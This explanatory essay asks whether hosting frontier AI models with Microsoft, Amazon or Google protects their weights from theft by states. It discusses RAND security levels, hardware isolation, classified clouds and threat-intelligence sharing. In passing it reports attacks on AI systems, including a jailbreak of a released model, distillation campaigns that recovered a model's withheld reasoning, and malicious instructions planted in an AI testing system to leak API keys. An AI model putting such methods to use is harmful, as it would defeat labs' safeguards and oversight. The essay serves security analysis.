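# Does hosting by Microsoft, Amazon or Google protect frontier AI models from theft?

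## What is the argument that big-tech hosting keeps AI models safe from theft?

OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, train and run their AI models largely in data centres that belong to Microsoft, Amazon and Google. These three dominate cloud computing, the business of renting out computers over the internet, and the industry calls them hyperscalers. A hyperscaler is usually also a business partner of the lab it hosts, and may own a stake in the lab or sell the lab's models to its own customers.

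Foreign governments have good reason to want a copy of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Some people defend AI labs' dependence on hyperscalers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google by arguing that these companies can keep government hackers out better than a lab could by itself. Opponents reply that each partner adds staff, buildings and contractual rights through which a copy could get out.

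### What a thief would take

Protecting a model from theft means guarding its weights, the numbers it learns in training. They determine how the model turns a question into an answer, and a frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, singled them out because they contain the results of everything costly about a model: the computing, the training data and the improvements in method. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs but still needs computing to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit, but a skilled thief might be able to work that out from the weights.

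Model theft is a safety problem as well as a commercial loss, because a lab's control over its model depends on keeping every copy where the lab's rules apply. The lab trains the model to refuse certain requests, watches for misuse and can close an abuser's account. Someone running a stolen copy escapes the monitoring and can train the refusals away. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of a cross-industry task force on defending AI against states, called this loss of control far more damaging than the loss of intellectual property. The lab also cannot recall a stolen copy. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

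Attackers can target more than a model's weights. A rival can train a new model on a frontier model's answers, a practice called distillation. A spy can also steal the techniques behind a model. RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers those techniques, which are spread across code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a short conversation. The hosting argument concerns weights, and it suits them well because nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers and a lab can confine them to a small number of well-guarded servers.

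### How a partner comes to hold the weights

Weights reach a partner's machines in three ways, and GPT-4 is an example of all three. The first is training. *Governing AI* (2023), a Microsoft policy paper, describes the supercomputer near Des Moines, Iowa, that the company built for OpenAI's exclusive use. It had more than 285,000 processor cores and more than 10,000 advanced AI chips. OpenAI's staff developed GPT-4 on it from San Francisco, so the weights were created in a building that OpenAI did not own.

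The next stage is inference, which means running the finished model to answer users. Microsoft ran GPT-4 on its Azure cloud, in data centres in several countries. Inference at this scale takes many chips but, as Microsoft noted, not the highly specialised cluster that training requires. This matters for security because a model trained at one site is then copied to many.

The last is resale, in which a cloud company's customers rent access to models, including other developers' models, through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, shows that Bedrock offers both OpenAI's models and Anthropic's Claude. Here the host takes over much of the operation. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Amazon places each developer's models in a dedicated AWS account that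 the developer cannot access. The host can also take over monitoring for misuse. Some developers require human review of what users send and receive, and AWS's *Data retention* describes a mode in which Amazon does that review and the developer never sees the content.

Hosting ranges from training, where the lab's engineers direct the work on rented machines, to resale, where the lab hands over a finished model and another company runs it. RAND treated these as separate environments to protect. Resale is closest to what RAND called on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model independently.

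### Five kinds of attacker and five levels of protection

Whether a host can keep a model's weights safe depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND's security levels have become the common standard for judging this, and how RAND developed them affects how far they can be relied on.

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies and six were government specialists in information security. The rest came from the security industry, independent AI work and the study of insider threats. With their help, RAND first defined five classes of attacking operation by the people, time and money involved. It then listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in, and looked for evidence that attackers had used each one. Experts scored how feasible each attack would be for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high),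 against an average technology company with ordinary defences. RAND matched a security level to each class, and generally assigned each defence to the lowest level at which the attack it blocks scored above 1.

| Attacker class | People | Time | Budget | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable hacker | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
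| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider with real access | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100, with state resources | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

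State attackers become prominent at OC4, so "nation-state-grade" protection on this scale means SL4 or SL5. Eight of the 38 attacks looked infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4, OC5 or both, so a company that plans only for criminals may never have considered them.

The definitions of SL4 and SL5 allow for some successful attacks by a determined state. An SL4 system can "likely thwart most" standard state operations, and the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 of those a year. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. The scores behind the levels apply to a single operation, and RAND pointed out that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts.

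Even so, SL4 requires four independent layers of security, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory even while a chip works on it. SL5 requires eight independent layers, and a lab would have to keep weights on a completely isolated network except in production use. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. The experts disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

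RAND also put ordinary cloud hosting on the scale, and it sits on the bottom rung. The only physical safeguard on the SL1 list is the use of cloud providers' data centres. RAND did credit modern cloud platforms with a variety of protections that come simply from using them, but in its scheme those protections stop amateurs. An argument about foreign intelligence services has to rest on something a hyperscaler does beyond its standard service. (As for the labs themselves, security reviews placed both at or just below level three of a five-level scale, according to a Financial Times story summarised in EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026).)

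### Who secures what

A host takes on only part of the job of defence. Cloud companies call this arrangement shared responsibility, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how it divides the work.

The host secures the buildings with guards, locks and cameras. It patches firmware (the low-level software built into a device), disposes of old equipment safely and restricts which of its staff can touch the machines. It also runs the network defences and the virtualisation layer, the software that divides physical machines among customers and keeps each customer out of the others' work.

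The customer secures what it controls on top of that. A lab decides which employees and programs may read the weights, writes and checks its own code, protects its accounts and trains its staff. Large hosts sell or give away tools for these tasks, such as encrypted storage and user access controls, but the lab has to set them up properly.

An attacker who tricks a lab engineer into giving up a login can copy the model's weights if the lab's settings allow that engineer to copy them. This can happen even when the host has met its own security responsibilities. Heim and colleagues therefore called the host's and the lab's security efforts complementary and warned that the host's protections could be ineffective if the lab neglects its own.

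### Where the argument comes from

Microsoft made an early version of this argument in *Governing AI*, in May 2023. A week before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress to license the most capable models. Microsoft endorsed the idea and proposed also licensing the data centres where developers build and run such models. To get a licence, an operator would have to meet standards of cybersecurity, physical security and "safety architecture", and perhaps comply with export controls. Developers would have to "know the cloud" they used, a phrase adapted from the rule that banks must know their customers.

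Security was central to the case. Microsoft wrote that data-centre operators "have a special role to play" in protecting highly capable models from attackers. It expected this to involve technical measures and a continuing exchange of threat intelligence (knowledge of who is attacking, and how) between the operator, the developer and a regulator. Microsoft had an obvious interest in the proposal, since it was inviting governments to license a kind of facility it already ran. But the proposal allowed a lab to build its own infrastructure instead of renting from a hyperscaler, if it met the same standards. In February 2024 Microsoft included data-centre security in its AI Access Principles, a set of public commitments about its AI business. The commitments included physical protection and encryption of data "in transit and at rest" (RCPmag, 2024).

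Heim and colleagues gave the fullest academic version of the argument a month later. They proposed that companies which supply computing should act as intermediaries between AI developers and governments, in four roles: securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. As securers, providers help to protect weights, training data and algorithms from theft. Large providers already spend heavily on security because their business depends on customers' trust, and some hold classified government data. AI companies that share a provider each "inherently" benefit from an investment that none of them had to make alone. Heim and colleagues thought many customers could not reach this baseline of security by themselves.

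They were much less confident about protection against state attackers. They wrote that a careful customer of a security-conscious provider probably has good protection against most opportunists, but that the usual measures are "almost certainly inadequate" against government-backed hacking groups. To address this, they said governments should set stricter security standards for both frontier developers and their providers.

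Both sources mainly describe what hosts should do and call for governments to ensure that they do it. Defending the labs' current dependence on hyperscalers requires the further claim that hyperscalers can already provide, or soon will, protection that a lab could not otherwise have.

### The argument in five premises

Put in full, that stronger version runs as follows.

1. Theft of frontier model weights by states is a serious safety risk.
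2. Hyperscalers can defend systems at or near the level that state attackers demand, SL4 to SL5.
3. Labs could not build such protection alone in the time available.
4. When a lab places its weights with a hyperscaler, the hyperscaler's protection passes on to the weights.
5. The gain in protection exceeds the risk from the extra access that hosting creates.

If all five hold, hosting by big tech makes the weights safer than the labs could make them alone.

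The first premise combines a point about harm with a point about incentives. RAND puts the budget of a standard state operation at up to $10 million, roughly an eighth of the reported cost of training GPT-4, so a government that wants a frontier model may find it much cheaper to steal one than to train one. The second premise could mean that a hyperscaler can defend its own most sensitive systems against a state, or that it offers customers the same defence. A hyperscaler might have such a defence without offering it to customers, and only protection that a lab can use helps the argument.

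The third claim depends on the words "alone" and "in time". Thiergart said in May 2025 that human-level AI might be less than two years away and that the work needed for SL5 should happen within one to two years. She also thought that SL5, unlike the lower levels, would require the labs, the hyperscalers and the US government to build a solution together. Her view supports the claim that labs cannot manage by themselves, but leaves open whether the help has to come from a company that hosts their models.

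Shared responsibility matters to the fourth premise because a host protects only the parts of the system it is responsible for, and only the copies of the weights it holds. Thiergart remarked that labs still sometimes kept weights on researchers' own laptops, where a data centre's security does not protect them.

The fifth premise compares the total risk of theft at a hyperscaler with the risk at a lab's own data centre. RAND stressed that different kinds of attack can give independent routes to the weights, and that strength against one does not make up for weakness against another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab runs its own data centre. Each year thieves have a 10% chance of getting the weights through the lab's staff and accounts and a separate 10% chance of getting them through the data centre. The chance that at least one route succeeds is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%. Suppose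 moving to a hyperscaler cuts the data-centre risk to 2% but adds a third route, through the hyperscaler's own staff and systems, with a 3% chance of success. The total risk falls to 1 − (0.9 × 0.98 × 0.97), or about 14%. If the risk from the third route were more than about 8%, the lab would be safer running its own data centre.

Nobody has published real values for these numbers, and real routes are not fully independent. The number of people at a partner who could reach the weights is disputed. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed even about how many people in total should have authorised access, and some said weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens. If the host's data centre were flawless and there were no third route, the lab in the example would still face the 10% risk from its own staff and accounts.

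## What protection can a hyperscaler build that a lab could not?

How much a lab gains by moving its weights to a hyperscaler depends first on how hard it is to steal from the hyperscaler's data centres. Amazon and Google publish long descriptions of their defences. Any rich company could buy many of these, such as cameras and metal detectors. Others took years of chip design, and they are the main argument for hosting.

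### The building, the disks and the supply chain

Google protects its data centres with vehicle barriers, cameras, biometric identification, metal detectors and laser-based intrusion detection. Amazon Web Services controls entry at the perimeter and again at the door, according to its *Nitro System security in context*, and monitors its infrastructure day and night. A lab with enough money could install all of this, even in a building it did not own. Google keeps some of its servers in other companies' data centres, where it runs its own cameras, metal detectors and biometric checks in addition to the landlord's security.

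Fences and scanners offer the least protection against people who have a reason to be inside, so Google counts rogue repair technicians among the threats to its hardware. A technician could steal a disk, tap a network cable, plug a malicious device into a server, or freeze a memory module and carry it out to try to read its contents (a cold boot attack). Google's metal detectors can catch someone leaving with a disk, but the company designed its encryption in case they don't. It encrypts data before writing it to disk and never stores the keys permanently on the machine that holds the disk. Before a used disk leaves Google's custody, the company wipes it and verifies the result twice, independently. If a disk fails this process, Google shreds it on site.

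Encryption protects a lab's data if someone steals a disk, but not if the thief also gets the keys. Google holds the keys by default, so the lab relies on Google to guard them. A lab can instead manage its own keys through Google's key management service, which can keep them in certified security hardware.

Google also has a two-person rule, under which an engineer needs a second authorised engineer's approval to carry out a sensitive operation. A company does not need to be large to adopt this rule. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the same kind of control at the lab, where a second employee must approve requests for access to model weights.

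Size matters more in the supply chain. An attacker could plant malicious firmware at the factory or tamper with a server on its way to the data centre. Google designs its own server boards and networking equipment, chooses its component vendors and works with them to audit the parts. A lab that buys finished servers knows less about what went into them, and a smaller buyer presumably has less power to make a manufacturer accept an audit.

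### Checking a server before it starts

Firmware is a good place for an attacker to hide because it runs before the operating system. An attacker who controls the firmware can keep access even after all the software above it is reinstalled.

Google protects its servers with a security chip called Titan, which sits between the memory that stores the start-up code and the processors that run it. When a server starts, it checks the digital signature on each piece of start-up software. If a check fails, the server cannot join the production network. Google also ties each server's identity to the security hardware and gives network credentials only to machines running the intended software. A server that had been tampered with would therefore be unable to communicate with the others, even if nobody noticed the tampering.

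A signature alone does not stop an attacker from reinstalling old firmware that Google signed before a vulnerability was found in it. Titan can block such versions after Google revokes them.

A lab could get this technology too, by asking its suppliers for hardware built on OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source designs for security chips that Google contributes to. It would probably be harder to get boards that give the chip control of the start-up process, and a system that tracks the identity and software of every machine and repairs or removes the ones that fail.

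### How Amazon locks out its own staff

Unlike a lab working in its own building, a cloud company has to protect machines that strangers share. A program called the hypervisor splits each server into virtual machines for these customers. Traditionally, it runs on the same processors as the customers' work, along with the software for networking, storage and management. Anyone who takes over this software, whether a dishonest administrator or a hacker with an administrator's password, may be able to read customers' data in memory.

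Amazon's Nitro system, launched in 2017, removes most of that layer from the server's main processors. According to AWS (2024), all the machines that EC2, Amazon's server-rental service, has launched since the start of 2018 use Nitro. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains that networking, storage and management run on separate cards inside the server. Each card is a small computer with its own Amazon-designed chip and firmware. The customer's work runs on the main board, which can reach the outside world only through these cards.

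At start-up, the main card, the Nitro Controller, verifies its own firmware stage by stage. If it finds a change, it does not decrypt the data needed to continue, and the server goes out of service. Meanwhile, the Nitro Security Chip keeps the main processors from starting until the controller has verified the rest of the server's firmware. The controller then loads a very small hypervisor with no networking software, no general-purpose file system and no shell (the command prompt administrators normally use to control a machine). The keys that encrypt storage and network traffic exist in readable form only in the cards' own memory.

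This leaves Amazon's staff with nothing to log in to. AWS says that even its most privileged operators must do maintenance through a limited set of administrative commands, none of which can return customer data. The system logs every use. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) adds that Amazon has written the restrictions on operators into its service terms, so they are contractual as well as technical.

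With this design, hacking an Amazon administrator should give an attacker far less access to a lab's data than it would in a traditional cloud. The design does not protect against a login stolen from the lab itself, because Nitro cannot distinguish the thief from the customer.

### What NCC Group checked

In late 2022 Amazon hired NCC Group, a security consultancy, to judge whether Nitro's design supports these promises. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of the resulting report, examined seven claims:

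1. No Amazon employee can log in to the underlying server.
2. No administrative command can reach customer content on it.
3. No employee can read customer content on the server's own storage or on encrypted storage volumes.
4. No employee can read encrypted data crossing the network.
5. Every administrative command requires authentication and authorisation.
6. The system logs every administrative command.
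7. Servers run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service, and no employee can put code on them directly.

The consultants upheld all seven and found no design gap that would undermine them. They also reported that if an operator turned malicious, the worst outcome would resemble a small hardware failure, because access tokens expire quickly and quotas cap how many machines one person can affect. Amazon regularly tests whether its monitoring of these commands catches suspicious behaviour in internal attack exercises, and the consultants reported that the monitoring works.

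Redford and Kuan were judging Nitro's design. They interviewed senior Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, and read Amazon's internal documents, but they did no hands-on testing and could not vouch that Amazon had built Nitro as the documents describe. They did not assess the hypervisor, the Nitro cards, the cards' firmware and software, or physical security. They also gave no assurance about later changes, including changes that someone might force on Amazon.

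The review is decent evidence that Amazon left its own staff no built-in means of access. It is much weaker evidence of protection against state attackers, who could exploit a bug in the hypervisor or the card firmware, or gain physical access to the hardware. The consultants did not cover the hypervisor, the firmware or the hardware.

Amazon has since built a new hypervisor component that controls all access to virtual machines' memory, and has produced a mathematical proof that the component is correct, as Saidi describes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*. Unlike testing, which tries a limited number of cases, the proof covers every possible state of a formal model of the software. Amazon proved that no unauthorised party can read or change a virtual machine's private data, that the code meets its specification, and that it is free of memory errors and crashes. Wilson puts the proof at 330,000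 lines, all checked by computer.

This is a real advance on interviews and documents, and few organisations of any kind have done anything like it. But the proof covers only the operations that start, run and close down a virtual machine. It also assumes that the hardware and the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code) work correctly, so its guarantee doesn't apply if a state tampers with the hardware. Amazon introduced the component in 2026 on machines with its Graviton5 processor, a general-purpose chip, whereas frontier models run on AI accelerators.

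### Do the protections reach the AI chips?

Accelerators, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs, do most of the arithmetic in training and inference. They have to hold the model's weights in memory while it runs, so a security design that covered only the ordinary processors would leave the weights in the accelerators' memory unprotected.

Amazon says that Nitro covers accelerators. In April 2024 it said that no employee has a mechanism for reaching data that customers send to an accelerator, and it named its Trainium and Inferentia chips and several kinds of GPU machine (AWSInsider, 2024). Amazon also lists model weights among the data that the operator of AI infrastructure "must have no ability to access". But Redford and Kuan examined claims about servers in general and did not separately assess the path between the main board and an accelerator.

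Google's design extends further down into the chips, with a component called Caliptra in the silicon of processors, GPUs and TPUs. Caliptra measures the firmware running there and signs a report of it. Google treats the edge of the chip package as the security boundary and distrusts every cable and circuit board outside it, because an insider could attach a listening device to them. Starting with the sixth-generation TPU, Google extended its wider hardware security architecture to TPUs to support Private AI Compute, its service for running AI models on users' private data. NCC Group (2025) used ten consultants and 100 person-days to review the service. The review covered the hardened TPU platform but not the AMD-based platform that protects the ordinary processors. Google built these protections for its own service, and a lab renting TPUs would need the same protection on the machines it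 rents.

Google encrypts traffic between workloads on its network but grants exemptions for high-performance work whose traffic stays behind the data centre's physical defences. These exemptions may matter more for AI than for most customers. Google does not say which work qualifies, but training a large model looks like an obvious candidate because thousands of chips exchange data constantly. Where an exemption applies, a technician who taps a cable could read the traffic.

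Microsoft's AI Access Principles are policy commitments and contain no design that outsiders could examine the way NCC Group examined Nitro's.

### How much of this does scale explain?

Security has large fixed costs, which favour big companies. A monitoring post staffed day and night takes 168 hours of work a week, or at least 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, not counting cover for holidays. The post costs the same whether it protects one data centre or helps to protect fifty. Designing a security chip or proving a hypervisor correct is an even clearer example of a fixed cost, because a company does the work once and then copies the result to every server.

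Suppose the whole programme (chips, firmware, proofs and round-the-clock staff) costs $1 billion a year, a figure invented for illustration. If 2026 revenue is roughly $500 billion for a hyperscaler and $50 billion for a leading lab, the programme would take 0.2% of the hyperscaler's revenue and 2% of the lab's. The lab would also get less for its money because it has fewer machines to protect.

Still, a lab could plausibly spend 2% of its revenue to protect its most valuable asset. When a lab's revenue was $1 billion, the same programme would have taken all of it. The cost argument was close to decisive for small labs, but it weakens as they grow. It also assumes that the lab needs everything the hyperscaler has, which is doubtful. Much of Nitro exists to isolate customers from one another and from Amazon's staff. A lab running its own servers has no other customers on them and no outside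 operator, so these protections only offset risks that hosting creates and are not an advantage over self-hosting.

A lab's own data centre would have administrators too, and somebody would have to lock them out of the weights. Amazon has already built tools for this. Nitro Enclaves are sealed compartments where a customer can process data that its own staff cannot reach. At first they worked only on ordinary processors. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Kazuya's transcript of a talk by Amazon staff, records that Amazon brought similar features to machines with GPUs and other AI accelerators in 2025. A lab that wanted the same on its own hardware would have to develop or buy it.

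Time is the bigger obstacle, and the hyperscalers' main advantage is that they started a decade ago. Amazon bought Annapurna Labs, the chip designer behind Nitro, in 2015 and launched the system in 2017. Enclaves followed in 2020, the outside review in 2023, and the proof of isolation in 2026. A lab could spend money to move faster and could skip the parts that serve only a shared cloud. Even so, it seems unlikely that a lab starting from nothing could build the rest in the one to two years that Thiergart thought were available for SL5.

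### Clouds for classified work

Amazon also runs separate clouds for the US government's classified work, and a frontier lab's weights are already in them. Anthropic lightly retrained a version of its model, Claude Gov, to refuse fewer requests in classified settings. In February 2026 Anthropic listed Claude Gov as running in AWS's Secret Cloud and Top Secret Cloud. Every user must have at least a Secret clearance, which requires a government background check, and must work from an accredited network.

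These rules exclude most potential attackers. On an ordinary cloud, anyone with an account can rent a virtual machine, and Google's threat list includes an attacker who does this to pick up data leaking from other customers' work on the same hardware. On a classified cloud, that attacker would first need to become, recruit or impersonate a cleared person on an approved network. States do manage this, but it is slower and riskier than opening an account. A lab could not create such an environment alone, however much it spent, because the government decides who gets a clearance and which networks it accredits.

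Commercial models run elsewhere because of the same rules. In February 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, directly to the public and through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Hardly any of the model's customers have a clearance or sit on an accredited network. The lab's own workforce would not meet the requirements either. Thiergart pointed out that US clearances take too long for the AI industry and that many of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens. She also thought that dividing information as strictly as secret programmes usually do would reduce the labs' productivity too much. She listed as an open question whether a lab could serve users at all under SL5 protection.

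Classified hosting makes weights harder to steal, but it also reduces safety because the lab sees less of what authorised users do with its models. Anthropic does not currently monitor how people use Claude Gov, although it screens commercial use of its strongest models for attempts to make chemical and biological weapons.

Hosting a model in a classified cloud protects only that copy. The most capable version of Claude Gov was built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic also served to ordinary customers from commercial data centres. A foreign intelligence service that wanted Sonnet 4.5 would have no reason to attack the Top Secret Cloud while other copies were easier to steal. Opus 4.6, the more valuable target, was not on the list of models for the classified clouds.

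## Does a partner's threat intelligence protect the lab?

A hyperscaler can warn a lab about who is likely to attack it and how. Microsoft, Amazon and Google each defend a huge number of customers, so they can use what they learn from an attack on one to protect the others. A lab that relied only on its own records might not learn of a state's newest methods until the state used them against it.

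### What a hyperscaler sees

Microsoft runs email and login systems for companies and governments worldwide. If a spy sends the same phishing email to fifty organisations, Microsoft may see all fifty attempts while each target sees one. In February 2024 it was tracking more than 300 hostile groups, including 160 state actors and 50 ransomware gangs (Microsoft, 2024). Its analysts and software compare the accounts and servers these groups use, which can reveal that an unfamiliar server belongs to a known group.

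Amazon gets a similar view from its network. AWS runs MadPot, a worldwide set of honeypots (decoy machines meant to attract attackers), and Mithra, a system that maps connections between internet domains. Google owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins at other companies. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on those investigations and on Google's observations of how people use its own model, Gemini.

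A lab sees much less of the internet than a hyperscaler does, but it may see an attacker's preparations if the attacker uses its model. Amazon caught the Russian intelligence group known as APT29 or Midnight Blizzard using hacked websites to trick visitors into authorising devices that the attackers controlled. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator, apparently from the same group, who used Claude to send phishing emails and to rebuild malware automatically whenever a security product detected it. Anthropic could identify more than 20 organisations that the operator had attacked or planned to attack. Microsoft had published research in July 2026 on one of the operator's methods, which reached victims through hotel Wi-Fi. Each company had part of the information, and a hyperscaler could not easily have got Anthropic's part.

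### How a warning reaches the lab

The best-documented warnings went from Microsoft to OpenAI. In the case the two companies disclosed in February 2024, Microsoft's analysts started from servers and accounts they already attributed to five state-linked groups, and passed their findings to OpenAI so that it could look for the same groups among its users. Two of the groups were Chinese, one Russian, one Iranian and one North Korean. The Russian group, which belongs to military intelligence, had asked the models about satellite communications and radar. The North Korean group had asked for help with phishing emails to experts on the region. The companies disabled all the accounts they linked to the groups. Microsoft had found no significant attacks that used the models.

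Microsoft (2025) described a second case in November 2025. Its incident responders had found SesameOp, a backdoor (a hidden means of controlling a hacked computer) that relayed the attacker's commands through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. Microsoft told OpenAI, which disabled an API key and an account. OpenAI would have struggled to discover the backdoor alone, because the malware was on somebody else's computer and its traffic to OpenAI used an ordinary feature.

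In both cases, the attackers misused OpenAI's models through normal access, and nothing suggests they were trying to copy the weights.

A warning about weight theft could follow the same path, though. If Microsoft noticed a state group setting up fake login pages aimed at a lab's engineers, it could send the lab the addresses of those pages. The lab could then block them, search its records for anyone who had already visited, replace stolen passwords and suspend those engineers' access to the weights in the meantime. This would reduce the risk from the lab's own staff and accounts, which the host's fences and security chips cannot do. Threat intelligence may therefore be more valuable to a lab than its small part in the argument for hosting suggests.

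### When Amazon warned more than the lab

A partner may also share its warning with people outside the lab. In June 2026 Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released to the public. They found a jailbreak, a way around the model's refusals, and used it to get information that could help in a cyberattack. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic. But Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem on a call with White House officials, who encouraged him to take it to the treasury secretary.

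The next day the government barred Anthropic from offering Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5 to any foreign national without approval. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it took both models offline that evening. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's findings, thought the response was far out of proportion to the findings. By September Anthropic was again offering Fable to the public.

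Amazon's discovery was about misuse and came from testing the model, so it is weak evidence about Amazon's ability to spot thieves. But it shows that a partner has its own relationship with the government and that the lab cannot control where a warning goes. A lab that expects this may become more reluctant to tell its partner about weaknesses, which would make the partner's intelligence less useful.

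### Distillation

Microsoft also warned OpenAI about distillation, according to anonymous sources in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025). In autumn 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API and suspected a link to the Chinese lab DeepSeek. The two companies were still investigating in January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model. OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. There is no public evidence that Microsoft's warning came in time to prevent the copying.

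By 2026 Chinese companies were distilling American models on a very large scale. Anthropic reported in September that it had disrupted campaigns by seven of them since February, and published figures for five:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
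| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The averages treat May to July as 92 full days. The other two companies were SenseTime, which bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which resold access to American models through a shell company.

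Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the companies reached it mostly through proxy services that open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. The companies especially wanted Claude's reasoning, the text it produces before answering, which is valuable training material. Anthropic tries to withhold this text and sends users a coded reference to it instead. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text.

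A secure data centre does not prevent any of this, because the lab's own servers send out the answers. Anthropic looks for accounts that behave like part of a proxy network, runs software that recognises extraction attempts, and makes users it suspects prove their identity. These measures depend on records of who is using the model and what they ask. A lab has those records when it serves its model directly, but when a hyperscaler resells the model, the hyperscaler may hold them instead, as Amazon does for some models on Bedrock. The lab then needs its partner's warnings partly because it has handed the monitoring to that partner.

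Google has seen some of the same proxy tools from outside. Its May report described a Chinese group that used them to pool Claude, OpenAI and Gemini accounts. Google published the tools' names, so any lab could search for them, but the report doesn't mention a private warning to Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Has a warning stopped a theft of weights?

None of these cases shows a partner's intelligence stopping the theft of a lab's weights. But attackers have become more interested in stealing models. In February, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported many distillation attempts by private companies but no direct attacks by state groups on frontier models. In May, Google still considered frontier models highly resilient to direct compromise, and saw attackers targeting the software around them.

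By September, Google was reporting that state spies and extortion gangs were increasingly targeting proprietary models and AI research, both at AI labs and elsewhere, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. One Chinese group was spying on AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America. Extortionists had stolen models, source code and prompts from companies in technology, healthcare, pharmaceuticals and media, and threatened to publish them. SecurityBrief reported that Google disrupted several of the campaigns in its report by disabling accounts and other assets. But the published details do not identify any frontier lab whose weights Google protected from theft.

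Anthropic's September report describes another near miss. A Russian-speaking criminal group planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, causing it to reveal the vendor's API keys for several labs' models. The group then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. Even if one had worked, the group might only have been able to use the model, since an API key does not let its holder copy the weights.

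Secrecy could explain the lack of a public success. Microsoft would not want to reveal how it had detected a spy, and a lab would gain little by announcing that someone had nearly stolen its model. The lack of a public success is therefore only weak evidence that partners don't help. The public cases show that Microsoft can spot hostile users and that OpenAI acts on the information it receives. But they are weak evidence that partners help prevent weight theft, because catching an intruder inside a lab's network is a different and probably harder job.

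### Does the lab need a partner for this?

Microsoft has offered to share some threat intelligence with labs that are not its partners. In February 2024 it promised to notify any AI provider if it caught a hostile group using that provider's services, and to share the relevant data. The promise covers misuse of a provider's AI but does not mention attacks on the provider's own systems, so a lab worried about theft of its weights would want a broader agreement.

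Hyperscalers also warn outsiders about attacks. In May 2026, Google discovered that criminals were preparing to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a widely used administration tool. It alerted the affected company and law enforcement and disrupted the operation before it did any damage (Fortune, 2026). A hyperscaler has good reasons to do the same for a lab, since the attackers may target the hyperscaler's own customers next.

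Labs have also built their own threat intelligence teams. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, policy enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information as its team's sources of leads. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse that its automated safeguards and investigators had found. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported that labs are recruiting people with intelligence experience, reportedly including some from the CIA at OpenAI. Such recruits can help a lab interpret a warning, but they cannot give it a view of millions of customers' email.

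Governments can fill part of that gap because their spies and intercepts collect information that no cloud company can see. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that six Chinese firms were distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The Next Web reported in *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* that China rejected the accusation. The warning covered four competing developers, regardless of which cloud each one used.

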